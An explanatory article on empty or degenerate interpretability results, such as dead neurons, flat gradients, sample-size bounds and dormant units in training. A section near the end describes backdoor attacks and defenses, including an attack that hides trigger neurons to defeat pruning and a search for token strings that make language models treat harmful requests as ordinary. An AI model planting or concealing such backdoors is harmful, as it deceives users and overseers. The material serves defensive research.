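# What failed or degenerate interpretability outputs reveal about a neural network

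## What is a degenerate output, and what can cause one?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes. Its tools take a network and a set of inputs and return something a person can inspect, such as a list of the parts of the network that respond to a picture, a heatmap laid over that picture, or a score for each word in a prompt. A degenerate output is a result that is empty, constant, zero or noise where the tool normally returns something informative. The network may have nothing to find at that spot, or the tool may have missed what is there. The output looks similar in both cases, so telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the tool calculates it.

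### Units, activation functions and gradients

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing elements. A unit is one of these: a single neuron, or in an image network a single convolutional channel, which applies the same small calculation at every position in the image. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a learned number called a weight, sums the products and adds one more learned number, the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation,

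$$z = w \cdot x + b.$$

An activation function $\phi$ then converts $z$ into the unit's output, or activation, $a = \phi(z)$, which goes to the next layer. A unit "fires" on an input when its activation is clearly different from zero.

A silent neuron's output depends on $\phi$. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is $\max(0, z)$, so every negative pre-activation becomes exactly zero. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to between 0 and 1. It never reaches exactly zero, but its slope falls from 0.25 at $z=0$ to about 0.007 at $z=5$ or $z=-5$. Guerzhoy (2016) warns in *Activation Functions*, a set of lecture slides, that a neuron pushed beyond these values of $z$ effectively "dies", because training can no longer change it. A neuron is saturated when it operates in such a flat region, where changing the input barely changes the output. GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, is $z\,\Phi(z)$,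 where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Its output for negative inputs is small but not exactly zero, about $-0.16$ at $z=-1$ and $-0.004$ at $z=-3$.

Most current language models use gated units, which pass one weighted sum through an activation function and multiply the result by a second weighted sum. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use them. A gated unit's output can therefore be close to zero because either factor is close to zero.

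The gradient collects the derivatives of an output with respect to each input. It measures how much the output would change if each input moved a little. For a ReLU unit, the gradient with respect to $x$ is $w$ when $z$ is positive and zero when $z$ is negative.

### The tools and their empty results

Attribution assigns each input or component a score for how much it contributed to an output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as dividing the credit for a single prediction. Many attribution methods use gradients. Feature visualization also uses them, starting from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise a chosen unit's activation. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input and measures the change in the output, while ablation replaces it with a fixed value, such as zero or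 its average. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and each dictionary element is called a latent. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. A lens translates activations from the middle of a language model directly into words.

Each of these can come back empty. The main kinds of degenerate output are:

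- dead units, whose output is zero on every input tested, and dead latents, which never fire on the data tested
- saturated activations, which hardly move when the input changes
- flat gradients, meaning derivatives that are zero or nearly zero at the point of measurement, and the blank attribution maps that result
- visualizations that come out blank or as noise
- attention maps (records of which earlier words a language model draws on) that stay fixed on one meaningless token
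- null effects, where patching or ablating a component leaves the output as it was
- failed readouts, where a probe does no better than guessing or a lens returns unrelated words

Papers use different terms for silent units. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) calls a neuron dormant when its output is zero. Elsewhere the term is used more loosely, for a unit whose average activation is very small relative to the rest of its layer. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) calls a neuron dead if its output falls to zero on the entire training set and stays there. Because smooth activation functions seldom output exactly zero, the paper also counts outputs smaller than a threshold, 0.01 in its experiments. All of these definitions depend on a particular dataset. The standard for a provably dead unit is much stricter, since its weights must rule out a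 nonzero output on any input that can reach it.

### Three explanations for an empty result

A degenerate output may be an artifact, which means it comes from the tool, its settings, the data or number rounding rather than from what the network computes. For example, a GELU unit with a pre-activation of $-7$ outputs roughly $-9 \times 10^{-12}$, which becomes exactly zero in the 16-bit number format float16 because the smallest positive value there is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. Artifacts can also come from a method's assumptions. *Position* (2026), which argues that interpretability researchers should declare such assumptions, points out that probing relies on the relevant information being concentrated in individual neurons or small subspaces. If the network spreads the information more widely, a probe aimed at a few neurons can fail even though the information is present.

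A degenerate output may instead accurately reflect the network. If a unit never fires, or an input has no influence, a better tool would return the same empty result.

In an intermediate case, the tool fails because of a real property of the network. Suppose a network can reach the same answer by two routes. A researcher who disables one will see little or no change, because the other suffices. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and cites it as a reason why ablations can leave behaviour unchanged. The measurement is accurate, but it would be wrong to infer that the disabled part did nothing, since the null effect results from the redundancy. Saturation can mislead in a similar way, because an input can matter even where the function is nearly flat. Sarpong and Commey give an example with one input where the gradient is only 0.034, although moving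 that input from its baseline to its actual value accounts for a change of 0.993 in the output.

Which explanation applies depends partly on what the researcher claims the result shows. A unit that did not activate on a thousand photographs may still respond to other inputs, so the result does not show that the unit does nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed as a source of error. The mismatch can produce false findings as well as misleading empty results. In the paper's demonstration, a simple probe had some success predicting the sentiment of film-review sentences from a version of BERT, a language model, whose weights were all random. Researchers therefore need both a positive control, where the effect is known to be present, and a negative control, where it is known to be absent. The tool has failed if it finds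 nothing in the first or finds the effect in the second.

### One unit, several empty outputs

A single ReLU unit is enough to show how these explanations get mixed up. Let it read two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, with weights of 1 and 2 and a strongly negative bias:

$$a = \max(0,\; x_1 + 2x_2 - 10).$$

The weighted sum of the inputs is at most 3, when both pixels are fully white. The pre-activation is therefore at most $-7$, so the unit outputs zero on every possible image and is provably dead.

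Now apply the tools. Recording the activation gives 0. The gradient is $(0, 0)$, because the ReLU is flat wherever $z$ is negative. Feature visualization updates the image by the rule

$$x \leftarrow x + \mu \nabla_x a,$$

with $\mu$ a step size, and since the gradient is zero, the random noise at the start is still there at the end. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, found the same problem in a function that just adds up the ReLU of every pixel. The best possible image is plain white, but pixels that start out negative never move. Activation patching fares no better on the dead unit, as it swaps one zero for another.

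The four methods agree, but their results all depend on the same fact, that $z$ is negative. For a ReLU, zero output on an image guarantees a zero gradient at that image, so a visualization started there will not change the image. The zero activation therefore guarantees the other results whether the unit is dead or merely off, and they can't help the researcher tell which it is. A visualization started from fresh noise adds at most one more image on which the unit is off.

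With a bias of $-2$ instead of $-10$, the unit is no longer dead. It responds to bright pairs of pixels, and its output for two white pixels is 1. But if no pixel in the test set is brighter than 0.5, the weighted inputs add up to at most 1.5, and the pre-activation stays at or below $-0.5$. The activation and the gradient are then zero on the whole test set. A visualization started from any of these images doesn't change, and patching between them has no effect. Every result matches those of the dead unit, but the cause is now the narrow test set.

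In this toy case, we can tell from the weights which unit is dead, because adding the bias to the largest possible weighted sum gives $-7$ for one unit and $+1$ for the other. (In a deep network it is harder to bound what can reach a unit.) Changing the visualization method also distinguishes the two units. Linse and colleagues keep the ordinary ReLU when computing the output, but use a small positive slope below zero when computing the gradient. Here, this gives the visualization a direction to move in, and both units end up with a white image. The unit with the bias of $-2$ fires on it and the other does not. So the original visualization failed on the live unit because of the method, and on the dead unit because no input can activate it.

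With GELU, once $z$ is below about $-0.75$, the output rises towards zero as $z$ becomes more negative. If a unit starts in this range, an optimizer that increases its activation will therefore push it further from firing, provided the gradient is large enough to change the image at all.

### What a wrong reading costs

In practice, a narrow test set can hide what a neuron does. Liu and colleagues studied networks with backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a trigger. One face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person chosen by the attacker. The team ran ordinary inputs through the network and removed neurons from its last convolutional layer, starting with the least active. The first neurons removed were inactive on both ordinary and triggered inputs, and removing them made no difference.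 The next were also inactive on ordinary inputs, so ordinary data alone could not distinguish them from the first group, but they were active when the trigger was present. Removing them weakened the attack. The team stopped pruning when accuracy on ordinary inputs had fallen by about 4%. By then, the attack's success rate had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for a speech system and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

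A test set can be narrow by accident. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the opposites of words such as "big" and "hot" in nine languages. One neuron in the last layer had an attribution score of 4.51% on the Arabic prompts and 0.00% on the rest. Only six of the 54 prompts were in Arabic, and a study that left them out would have scored this neuron at zero. These scores measure how much the neuron contributed to the answer, not whether it fired, but a narrow test set can make a neuron look inactive in the same way.

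Researchers can also wrongly conclude that nothing is happening in a neuron because they are used to ReLUs and treat the region below zero as inactive, although GELU and similar functions pass some signal there. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested this assumption in three language models by setting negative pre-activations to zero in about 1% of the neurons in each layer, choosing those whose pre-activations departed furthest from a bell curve. Accuracy on grammar tests dropped sharply. When they instead altered the neurons closest to a bell curve, they needed roughly 35% per layer in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen to harm general text prediction as much as the first change had, and grammar stayed mostly intact. Altering a random 1% also did much less harm, so the result does not show that the negative region matters in every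 neuron, but it does show that researchers who ignore the region by default can miss a mechanism on which the model's grammar depends.

A correct "nothing here" result is also useful, most obviously because nobody has to study or run a part that does nothing. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues encouraged units to die during training and deleted them as they died. With about 80% of its weights gone, their image classifier needed 49% of the original computation per image, and training took 81% as long. Accuracy fell from 75.0% to 71.5%. Deleting a unit that is silent on all the training data cannot change the network's answers on that data, so the drop in accuracy presumably comes from the pressure that killed the units.

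Nearly unused units can also result from a fault in training. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes a language model of about 30 million parameters in which roughly half of the units in the first two blocks were nearly unused. The suspected cause was that weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks weights, was too strong for some units relative to the gradient they received. Rebalancing the two for each unit removed 95% of the nearly unused units and slightly lowered the model's prediction error in every run. AdamW, a common training method that applies the decay separately from the gradient, left fewer than 1% of units nearly unused and also reached a lower error. The units really were idle, but because of the training settings rather than because the model had no use for them.

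## Is a neuron that never fires really dead?

In the two-pixel example, the dead unit and the unit that only needed brighter pixels were both silent on the test set, so the test could not distinguish them. In a real network, a larger and more varied test set makes it less likely that a neuron is silent only because the right inputs were missing, and you can sometimes tell from the neuron's weights whether it is dead.

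### Silent neurons in the OPT models

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) counted silent neurons in the feed-forward layers of OPT, a family of openly available language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These layers process each token (a word or a piece of one) separately. OPT uses the ReLU, so a neuron either fires or outputs exactly zero, and the count needs no threshold. The test text was more than 20 million tokens long and included Wikipedia articles, Reddit comments, computer code, maths problems, legal texts, medical abstracts and proceedings of the European Parliament.

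In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired. The silent neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had proportionally more of them. In the layers with the most silent neurons, the remaining neurons also fired least often. The 350-million-parameter model was the exception, with no silent neurons. It applies layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, after each block instead of before it. The researchers suspect this explains the difference.

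Voita and colleagues explain the general pattern by noting that early layers deal largely with a limited number of individual words and short phrases, so a large model has enough neurons to reserve one for each. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 neurons that responded to between one and five tokens and almost nothing else. One fired for "weather" and its variants with a capital letter or a leading space. This neuron would have looked dead on a corpus that never mentioned the weather. Voita and colleagues accept that some of their silent neurons could be similar detectors for patterns too rare to appear in their 20 million tokens.

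Voita and colleagues also found neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text is about. If such a neuron fires at the first three positions of a 2,048-token passage, it is active on about 0.15% of tokens. A researcher who skipped the opening tokens would count it as dead. This mistake is easy to make because there are good reasons to skip those tokens. When Voita and colleagues searched for word detectors, they left out the marker that opens each text because it accounted for most of the firings of many neurons.

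### What 20 million silent tokens rule out

Suppose a neuron fires on a fraction $p$ of all tokens, and that the test tokens are independent of one another. The probability that it stays silent on all $N$ of them is $(1-p)^N$, which for small $p$ is close to $e^{-pN}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$e^{-pN} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If a neuron never fires in $N$ independent tokens, its firing rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence, because a neuron that fired more often would have had less than a 5% chance of staying silent throughout. For $N$ = 20 million, the bound is $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$, or one firing in 6.7 million tokens. A neuron firing at that rate would still fire about 150,000 times in a trillion tokens, and about 27,000 times in the 180 billion tokens of OPT's training data.

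This bound applies to one neuron chosen in advance. A feed-forward layer in the 66-billion-parameter model has 36,864 neurons, and a researcher who wants 95% confidence for all of them at once has to divide the 5% error allowance by 36,864. The bound then rises from $3/N$ to about $13.5/N$.

Correlated text weakens it further. Real tokens come in documents, and a rare word tends to appear many times in one document and not at all in most others. Suppose the 20 million tokens consist of 10,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each, and that a neuron fires 50 times in any document on its subject. What matters now is how many documents the researcher sampled, and 10,000 silent documents allow the subject to appear in up to 3 in 10,000. That corresponds to a firing rate of

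$$\frac{3}{10{,}000} \times \frac{50}{2{,}000} = 7.5 \times 10^{-6},$$

which is 50 times the earlier bound and would allow 7.5 million firings in a trillion tokens. More text from the same documents would barely help, whereas more documents would.

The bound also doesn't cover kinds of text missing from the sample. A neuron that never fires on English prose, however large the sample, may still fire often on Arabic.

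Researchers who count dead latents in sparse autoencoders face the same problem. A count within a single batch often marks rare features as dead, so *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts over windows of ten to fifty million tokens.

### A proof from the weights

For some neurons, a short calculation replaces the sampling. In most language models, layer normalization comes just before the feed-forward layer and fixes the size of what the neuron can receive. It divides the activations by their standard deviation (or a similar measure of size), so the resulting vector $\hat{x}$ has length at most $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of activations. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$. Both can be folded into the neuron's own weights and bias:

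$$w_{\text{raw}} \cdot (g \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b_{\text{raw}} = \underbrace{(w_{\text{raw}} \odot g)}_{w} \cdot\, \hat{x} + \underbrace{(b_{\text{raw}} + w_{\text{raw}} \cdot \beta)}_{b},$$

where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The product $w \cdot \hat{x}$ is largest when $\hat{x}$ points in the same direction as $w$, and then equals the product of the two lengths. If $\hat{x}$ has length at most $R$, the pre-activation satisfies

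$$z \le b + R\,\lVert w \rVert.$$

When the right-hand side is negative, a ReLU neuron is provably dead.

A model with $d$ = 4,096 has $R = 64$, so the weighted sum for a neuron with $\lVert w \rVert = 0.5$ can reach at most 32. If $b = -40$, the pre-activation never rises above $-8$, so the neuron is dead on any text. If $b = -20$, the limit is $+12$, and the test is inconclusive. The neuron fires only if $w \cdot \hat{x}$ exceeds 20, so the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights must exceed 20/32, or 0.625. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have cosines of around 0.016, so a random input would essentially never fire this neuron. But activations in a trained network are far from random, and the calculation does not show whether any actual text produces an input so closely aligned with the weights.

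For the second neuron, the researcher can look for a text that makes it fire. It makes sense to search for a high pre-activation instead of a high output, because a silent ReLU's output has no gradient to follow. Finding a single text that makes the neuron fire proves that it is alive, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is dead, because the search may have missed the right text.

The test only works if the neuron has a negative bias, and many recent models have no biases. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the now-standard gated feed-forward layer, which has no bias terms. If the normalization adds no bias either, $b$ is zero and $b + R\lVert w \rVert$ can't be negative. Proving a neuron dead in such a model requires knowing more about its possible inputs than their length.

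### Units with no exact zero

OPT, from 2022, uses a plain ReLU, which has since become unusual. Most gated units use SiLU, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, which like GELU has no flat stretch at exactly zero. For a GELU neuron, the weight test gives only an upper limit on the size of the output. If $z$ never rises above $-8$, the output is at most about $5 \times 10^{-15}$ in magnitude, which is negligible but not zero. Without such a guarantee, researchers counting dead neurons have to decide how small a neuron's output must be for it to count as dead.

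Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, required an output of exactly zero for ReLU, and an output between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ on the whole dataset for the other functions. They tested the first, middle and last layers of several models on questions, film reviews and online comments. These are the shares of neurons that met the definition:

| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
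|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits hardly changed the counts, so low precision doesn't explain why these neurons are silent. Singh and Sajjad suspect that SiLU accounts for the low numbers in the last three rows. The threshold may be part of the reason. GELU and SiLU both dip below zero before flattening out, but SiLU's dip is deeper and wider. A neuron held well below zero meets the $\pm 0.1$ condition with GELU if its pre-activation stays below about $-1.5$, but with SiLU it has to stay below about $-3.5$. With a threshold of 0.01, which Dufort-Labbé and colleagues used in their pruning experiments, the limits would be about $-2.7$ and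 $-6.5$. Two networks with identical pre-activations could therefore get very different counts, and we can't separate this effect from a real difference between the models using the table alone.

In a gated unit, the layer multiplies the activation function's output by a second weighted sum. Singh and Sajjad record the value before this multiplication. If the first factor is 0.1 and the second is 20, the recorded value counts as dead even though the unit passes on 2.

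A relative threshold compares each neuron with the rest of its layer instead of using a fixed cutoff. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) applied one to Rnj-1, an open model trained with the Muon optimizer, and classed 5,633 of its 524,288 neurons as dead. It found nearly the same dead neurons on web text, code and maths.

Cetin and colleagues restored exact zeros by putting a ReLU back into the gated unit, and they added a mild penalty on activations during training. Each layer of their 1.5-billion-parameter model has 5,632 neurons, and on average fewer than 30 were active on any one token, with essentially no loss in task performance. The average neuron in this model is therefore silent on more than 99% of tokens, so silence on a handful of tokens is very weak evidence that a neuron is dead.

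### Silent on one example or on all of them

Some studies nevertheless classify neurons on very few tokens. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual language model, the same example in ten languages. They called a neuron "non-activated" if its output was zero or negative at the last token of all ten versions. Non-activated neurons outnumbered the others overall, but on a test of factual knowledge, fewer than 10% of them stayed inactive across all the examples. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason for caution about pruning.

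This result is compatible with the OPT count because the two studies test neurons on different amounts of text. In both, an inactive neuron's pre-activation must be zero or negative, which is exactly when BLOOMZ's GELU outputs zero or a negative value and when a ReLU outputs zero. But *Sharing Matters* requires this on only ten tokens, while the OPT study requires it on more than 20 million, so it is unsurprising that most neurons inactive on ten tokens fire on some other example.

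Wang and colleagues also checked every token of an input instead of only the last, and found that fewer than 0.8% of the non-activated neurons stayed inactive throughout. Any neuron that was dead in the OPT sense, meaning silent on every token of every input, would have to be in this group. BLOOMZ-7B can therefore have very few such neurons, at least compared with the early layers of OPT-66B. The models do seem to differ, even though the two studies' headline percentages measure different things.

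### Neurons that wait for a planted trigger

The inputs discussed so far were missing from the test data by chance, but a backdoor attacker deliberately chooses a trigger that the defender's test data will not contain, so a statistical bound based on that data offers no protection. As described earlier, Liu and colleagues weakened such attacks by removing the neurons that were least active on ordinary inputs.

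Silence also helped some backdoors survive retraining. Liu and colleagues tried fine-tuning, a short round of further training on clean data. It removed the face-recognition backdoor, but the attack on the speech system still succeeded 43.5% of the time, and the traffic-sign attack 92.1% of the time. A ReLU neuron that is silent on all the clean data gets a zero gradient, so fine-tuning doesn't change its weights. Fine-pruning, which removes the quietest neurons before fine-tuning the network, lowered those two rates to 2.0% and 28.8%.

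The team then designed an attack against pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its silent neurons, and trains the backdoor into the rest, so that ordinary and triggered inputs use the same neurons. The attacker then puts the removed neurons back, lowering their biases to keep them silent. A defender who prunes the quietest neurons will remove these first and leave the backdoor intact. In the face-recognition network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were silent on both kinds of input. By the time pruning began to weaken the attack, accuracy on ordinary faces had fallen below 23%. Fine-pruning still worked against the face and speech versions of this attack, because the backdoor neurons were now active on clean data and fine-tuning could change them.

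Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor could also work without silent neurons, by suppressing neurons that are normally active or making them fire more strongly than usual.

Later evaluations of fine-pruning have been less favourable. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) compared many defenses and rated the overall effectiveness of fine-pruning and similar methods as limited. *TARE* (2026) retested several defenses and found that the same method could succeed in one setup and fail in another. Against one attack, fine-pruning and two other defenses failed to remove the backdoor in all eight runs with different random seeds.

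In language models, removing the parts that matter least on clean data has had modest results. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) tested a version of BERT that tended to label negative reviews as positive when they contained a trigger, in this case a particular sentence structure. They removed the attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) with the smallest gradients on clean data, then fine-tuned the rest. The trigger then flipped 31.7% of negative reviews to positive, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. But fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning lowered this to 33.4%, so the choice of heads contributed little.

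In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) first search for a short string of tokens that makes the model treat harmful requests like ordinary ones, as a stand-in for the attacker's trigger. They then compare each neuron's average activation with and without this string, and scale down the weights of the neurons that change most, rather than looking for silent ones. Across six language models, this cut the attack's success rate by more than 95% in relative terms while changing only 0.1% of the neurons.

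One of the method's two selection rules accepts only neurons that are already positive on ordinary prompts and become much more active with the trigger. The other accepts neurons whose activation changes sign. A neuron whose output is exactly zero on ordinary prompts would satisfy neither rule, yet suppressing the selected neurons disabled most of the attacks. Li and colleagues could find those neurons only because they already had an input that triggered the backdoor.

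## Why do units fall silent in training, and does it matter?

Some units are silent before training starts, but many fall silent during training. The causes include oversized updates, changing training targets and the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. It is harder to say whether silent units harm the network, and the evidence differs between networks that have finished learning and those that still have to adapt.

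### How a ReLU unit dies

Training measures the network's error with a number called the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. For a ReLU unit with pre-activation $z = w \cdot x + b$, the gradients on one example are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta \,\mathbf{1}[z>0]\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta \,\mathbf{1}[z>0],$$

where $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's output, and $\mathbf{1}[z>0]$ is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. An example that leaves the unit off therefore has no effect on its weights. The weights that carry the unit's output to the next layer get no gradient either, because their gradient is proportional to that output.

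Suppose a unit takes one input between 0 and 1 and has $w = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, so it is on for every input. Training then reaches an example with $x = 1$ and $\delta = 4$. If the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is 0.5, both $w$ and $b$ drop by 2, to $-1$ and $-1.5$. The pre-activation now lies between $-2.5$ and $-1.5$ whatever the input, so the unit is off on all the data. Every later gradient is zero, so training can't turn the unit back on. With a learning rate of 0.05, $w$ and $b$ would have dropped only to 0.8 and 0.3, and the unit would have stayed on.

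A dead unit in a deeper layer can recover because its inputs come from earlier units that are still learning, and these inputs may shift until one of them produces a positive pre-activation. A first-layer unit can't recover this way because its inputs are the data themselves. Weight decay also acts on dead units. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) points out that it shrinks the weights of dormant neurons with no gradient to oppose it. But if decay shrinks $w$ and $b$ at the same rate, $z$ moves towards zero without changing sign, so decay alone does not revive the unit.

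Dufort-Labbé and colleagues compare this one-way movement to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper that lets molecules pass in only one direction. When they trained an image classifier with 3,904 convolutional filters, the number of inactive filters jumped early in training, and few recovered later. Higher learning rates made more filters inactive.

They also tested how noise affects unit death, using small networks trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Ordinary training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so every update contains random error. Updates made of this error alone killed about as many units as ordinary training did, while updates made of Gaussian noise killed far fewer. Their explanation is that batch noise affects only live units, since dead ones have no gradient, whereas Gaussian noise also changes the weights of dead units, so they can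 recover.

A network can also be dead before its first update. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) calls a layer dead when all its units are off on every input, and a single dead layer is enough to kill the whole network, because nothing that depends on the input gets past it. If the starting weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, and the biases are zero, each unit has a one-half chance of being on for a given input. All $n$ units in a layer are then off with probability $2^{-n}$, and the input gets through $k$ layers with probability

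$$(1 - 2^{-n})^k.$$

With ten layers of two units, this is about 5.6%, but with ten layers of ten units it is 99%. *A Weight Initialization Based on the Linear Product Structure for Neural Networks* (2021) states that the probability that a network is "born dead" approaches 1 as the network gets deeper and 0 as its layers get wider. Layers in current language models have thousands of units, so this is mainly a risk for narrow, deep networks.

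A good initialization doesn't protect units during training. In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) analysed the training of a single ReLU unit and concluded that dying units can learn more slowly however the weights are initialized. In their image classifiers, units in layers without skip connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) were generally on less than half the time by the end of training. Units closer to the output tended to be on the least, whereas the silent neurons in OPT were all in the first half of the network.

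### Dead filters in an image classifier

Researchers have sometimes noticed dead units just by looking at them. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined AlexNet, the image classifier that had set a record on the ImageNet benchmark the year before. Its first layer slides 11-by-11-pixel filters across the image in steps of four pixels (the stride). The filters picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and some looked "dead". The second layer showed aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling the image too coarsely.

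Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The new layer had more distinctive features and fewer dead ones. The network's first guess was wrong on 38.4% of validation images, compared with 40.5% for their copy of AlexNet, and its top five guesses missed the correct answer on 16.5%, compared with 18.1%.

Because Zeiler and Fergus made both changes together, the result doesn't show which one revived the filters. It also doesn't show that reviving them improved the accuracy. Halving the stride gives each filter about four times as many positions in the image, which could help even if the number of dead filters stayed the same. The new model also had full connections in three later layers where AlexNet's were split between two graphics processors. Zeiler and Fergus judged the filters by eye and didn't report a count. Still, the dead filters were a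 useful symptom because, together with the aliasing, they pointed to a first layer that sampled the image badly.

### Dormant neurons in reinforcement learning

Better evidence on the cost of silence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, scored each neuron by dividing its average absolute activation by the average for its layer:

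$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|}.$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$, and $H$ is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0$, only neurons that are silent on all the data count as dormant. A higher threshold can also include neurons that respond only to rare inputs. In a layer where the average activation is 1, a neuron that outputs 5 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest scores 0.005, so it is dormant at $\tau = 0.01$, although it may be important for those inputs.

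Sokar and colleagues mainly studied DQN, an agent that plays Atari games by estimating how much reward each move will eventually bring. Even at $\tau = 0$, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training. They suspected the cause was DQN's training targets, which change as the agent learns because they depend on its own estimates.

In an image classifier trained with fixed labels, dormancy fell over time. Shuffling the labels at intervals made it rise, with a sharp increase at each shuffle. Dormancy also rose in agents trained on a fixed set of recorded games, where the inputs stayed constant but the targets still moved. When the agents were given fixed random targets instead, dormancy fell. Moving targets therefore seem to be the main cause, and changing inputs seem to matter much less.

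ReDo, a remedy for dormant neurons, periodically finds them, gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. Resetting a fully silent neuron doesn't immediately change the network's output, because the neuron contributed nothing before the reset and its outgoing weights are zero just after it. But the neuron can now fire, so its outgoing weights receive a gradient and it can start learning.

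The team tested ReDo on 17 Atari games with five runs per game. Making many updates for each step of play normally worsens DQN's performance and produces more dormant neurons. With ReDo, the agent avoided this decline and even benefited from the extra updates. ReDo also did better than weight decay or periodically resetting a whole layer. Making the network two or four times wider helped only slightly and left the percentage of dormant neurons about the same.

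The gain could have come from resetting neurons in general, so control experiments reset random neurons, and then the most active ones. Both made performance collapse, which shows that the choice of neurons matters. But a threshold of 0.1 worked best, better than 0.025 or 0, so some of the benefit may come from resetting neurons that were weak but not silent.

Sokar and colleagues also found that they could delete dormant neurons during training without affecting the agent's performance. This is compatible with ReDo's success, because a neuron that contributes nothing now could still become useful. They also trained a network with many dormant neurons to imitate a strong agent, and its performance got worse over time while a freshly initialized network kept improving. The two networks differed in more than their dormant neurons, though, so the ReDo experiments are better evidence that dormancy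 matters.

### Measuring gradients instead of activations

A neuron's activation shows how strongly it responds now, but its gradient may be a better guide to whether it can still learn. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called GraMa, which has the same form as the dormancy score but uses the average size of the neuron's gradient instead of its average activation.

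In a plain ReLU network, any neuron with a dormancy score of zero also has a GraMa score of zero if the gradient is measured before the ReLU, because no gradient passes back through a ReLU that is off. The gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's output can still be nonzero. In a ReLU image classifier that had to learn new categories every 15 passes through the data, resetting the neurons picked out by one score improved accuracy about as much as resetting those picked out by the other.

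With other activation functions, the scores can disagree in both directions. A tanh unit's output runs from $-1$ to 1. At $z = 0.01$, it outputs about 0.01 and its slope is almost exactly 1, so it looks dormant but can learn easily. At $z = 4$, it outputs 0.999 but its slope is only 0.0013, so it looks very active but can barely learn.

Liu, Wu and colleagues describe two more sources of disagreement. Some networks add several branches together before the activation function, so the measured activation doesn't show what each branch contributed. Normalization layers also rescale activations, which weakens the link between a neuron's size and its role.

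They tested an agent with both of these features on a task in which a simulated dog learns to walk. ReDo missed many neurons with small gradients and reset many with large ones. When they gave another agent sigmoid or tanh units, ReDo sometimes did worse than no resetting. Resetting by gradient did better, although the share of inactive neurons still grew with tanh.

A neuron may also have a small gradient because it has finished learning. Liu, Wu and colleagues followed 1,000 neurons with low GraMa scores and found that none rose above the threshold later in training, but this doesn't rule out that the neurons had finished learning. In their more informative pruning test, removing the low-gradient neurons reduced performance only slightly, and by less than removing the neurons chosen by activation.

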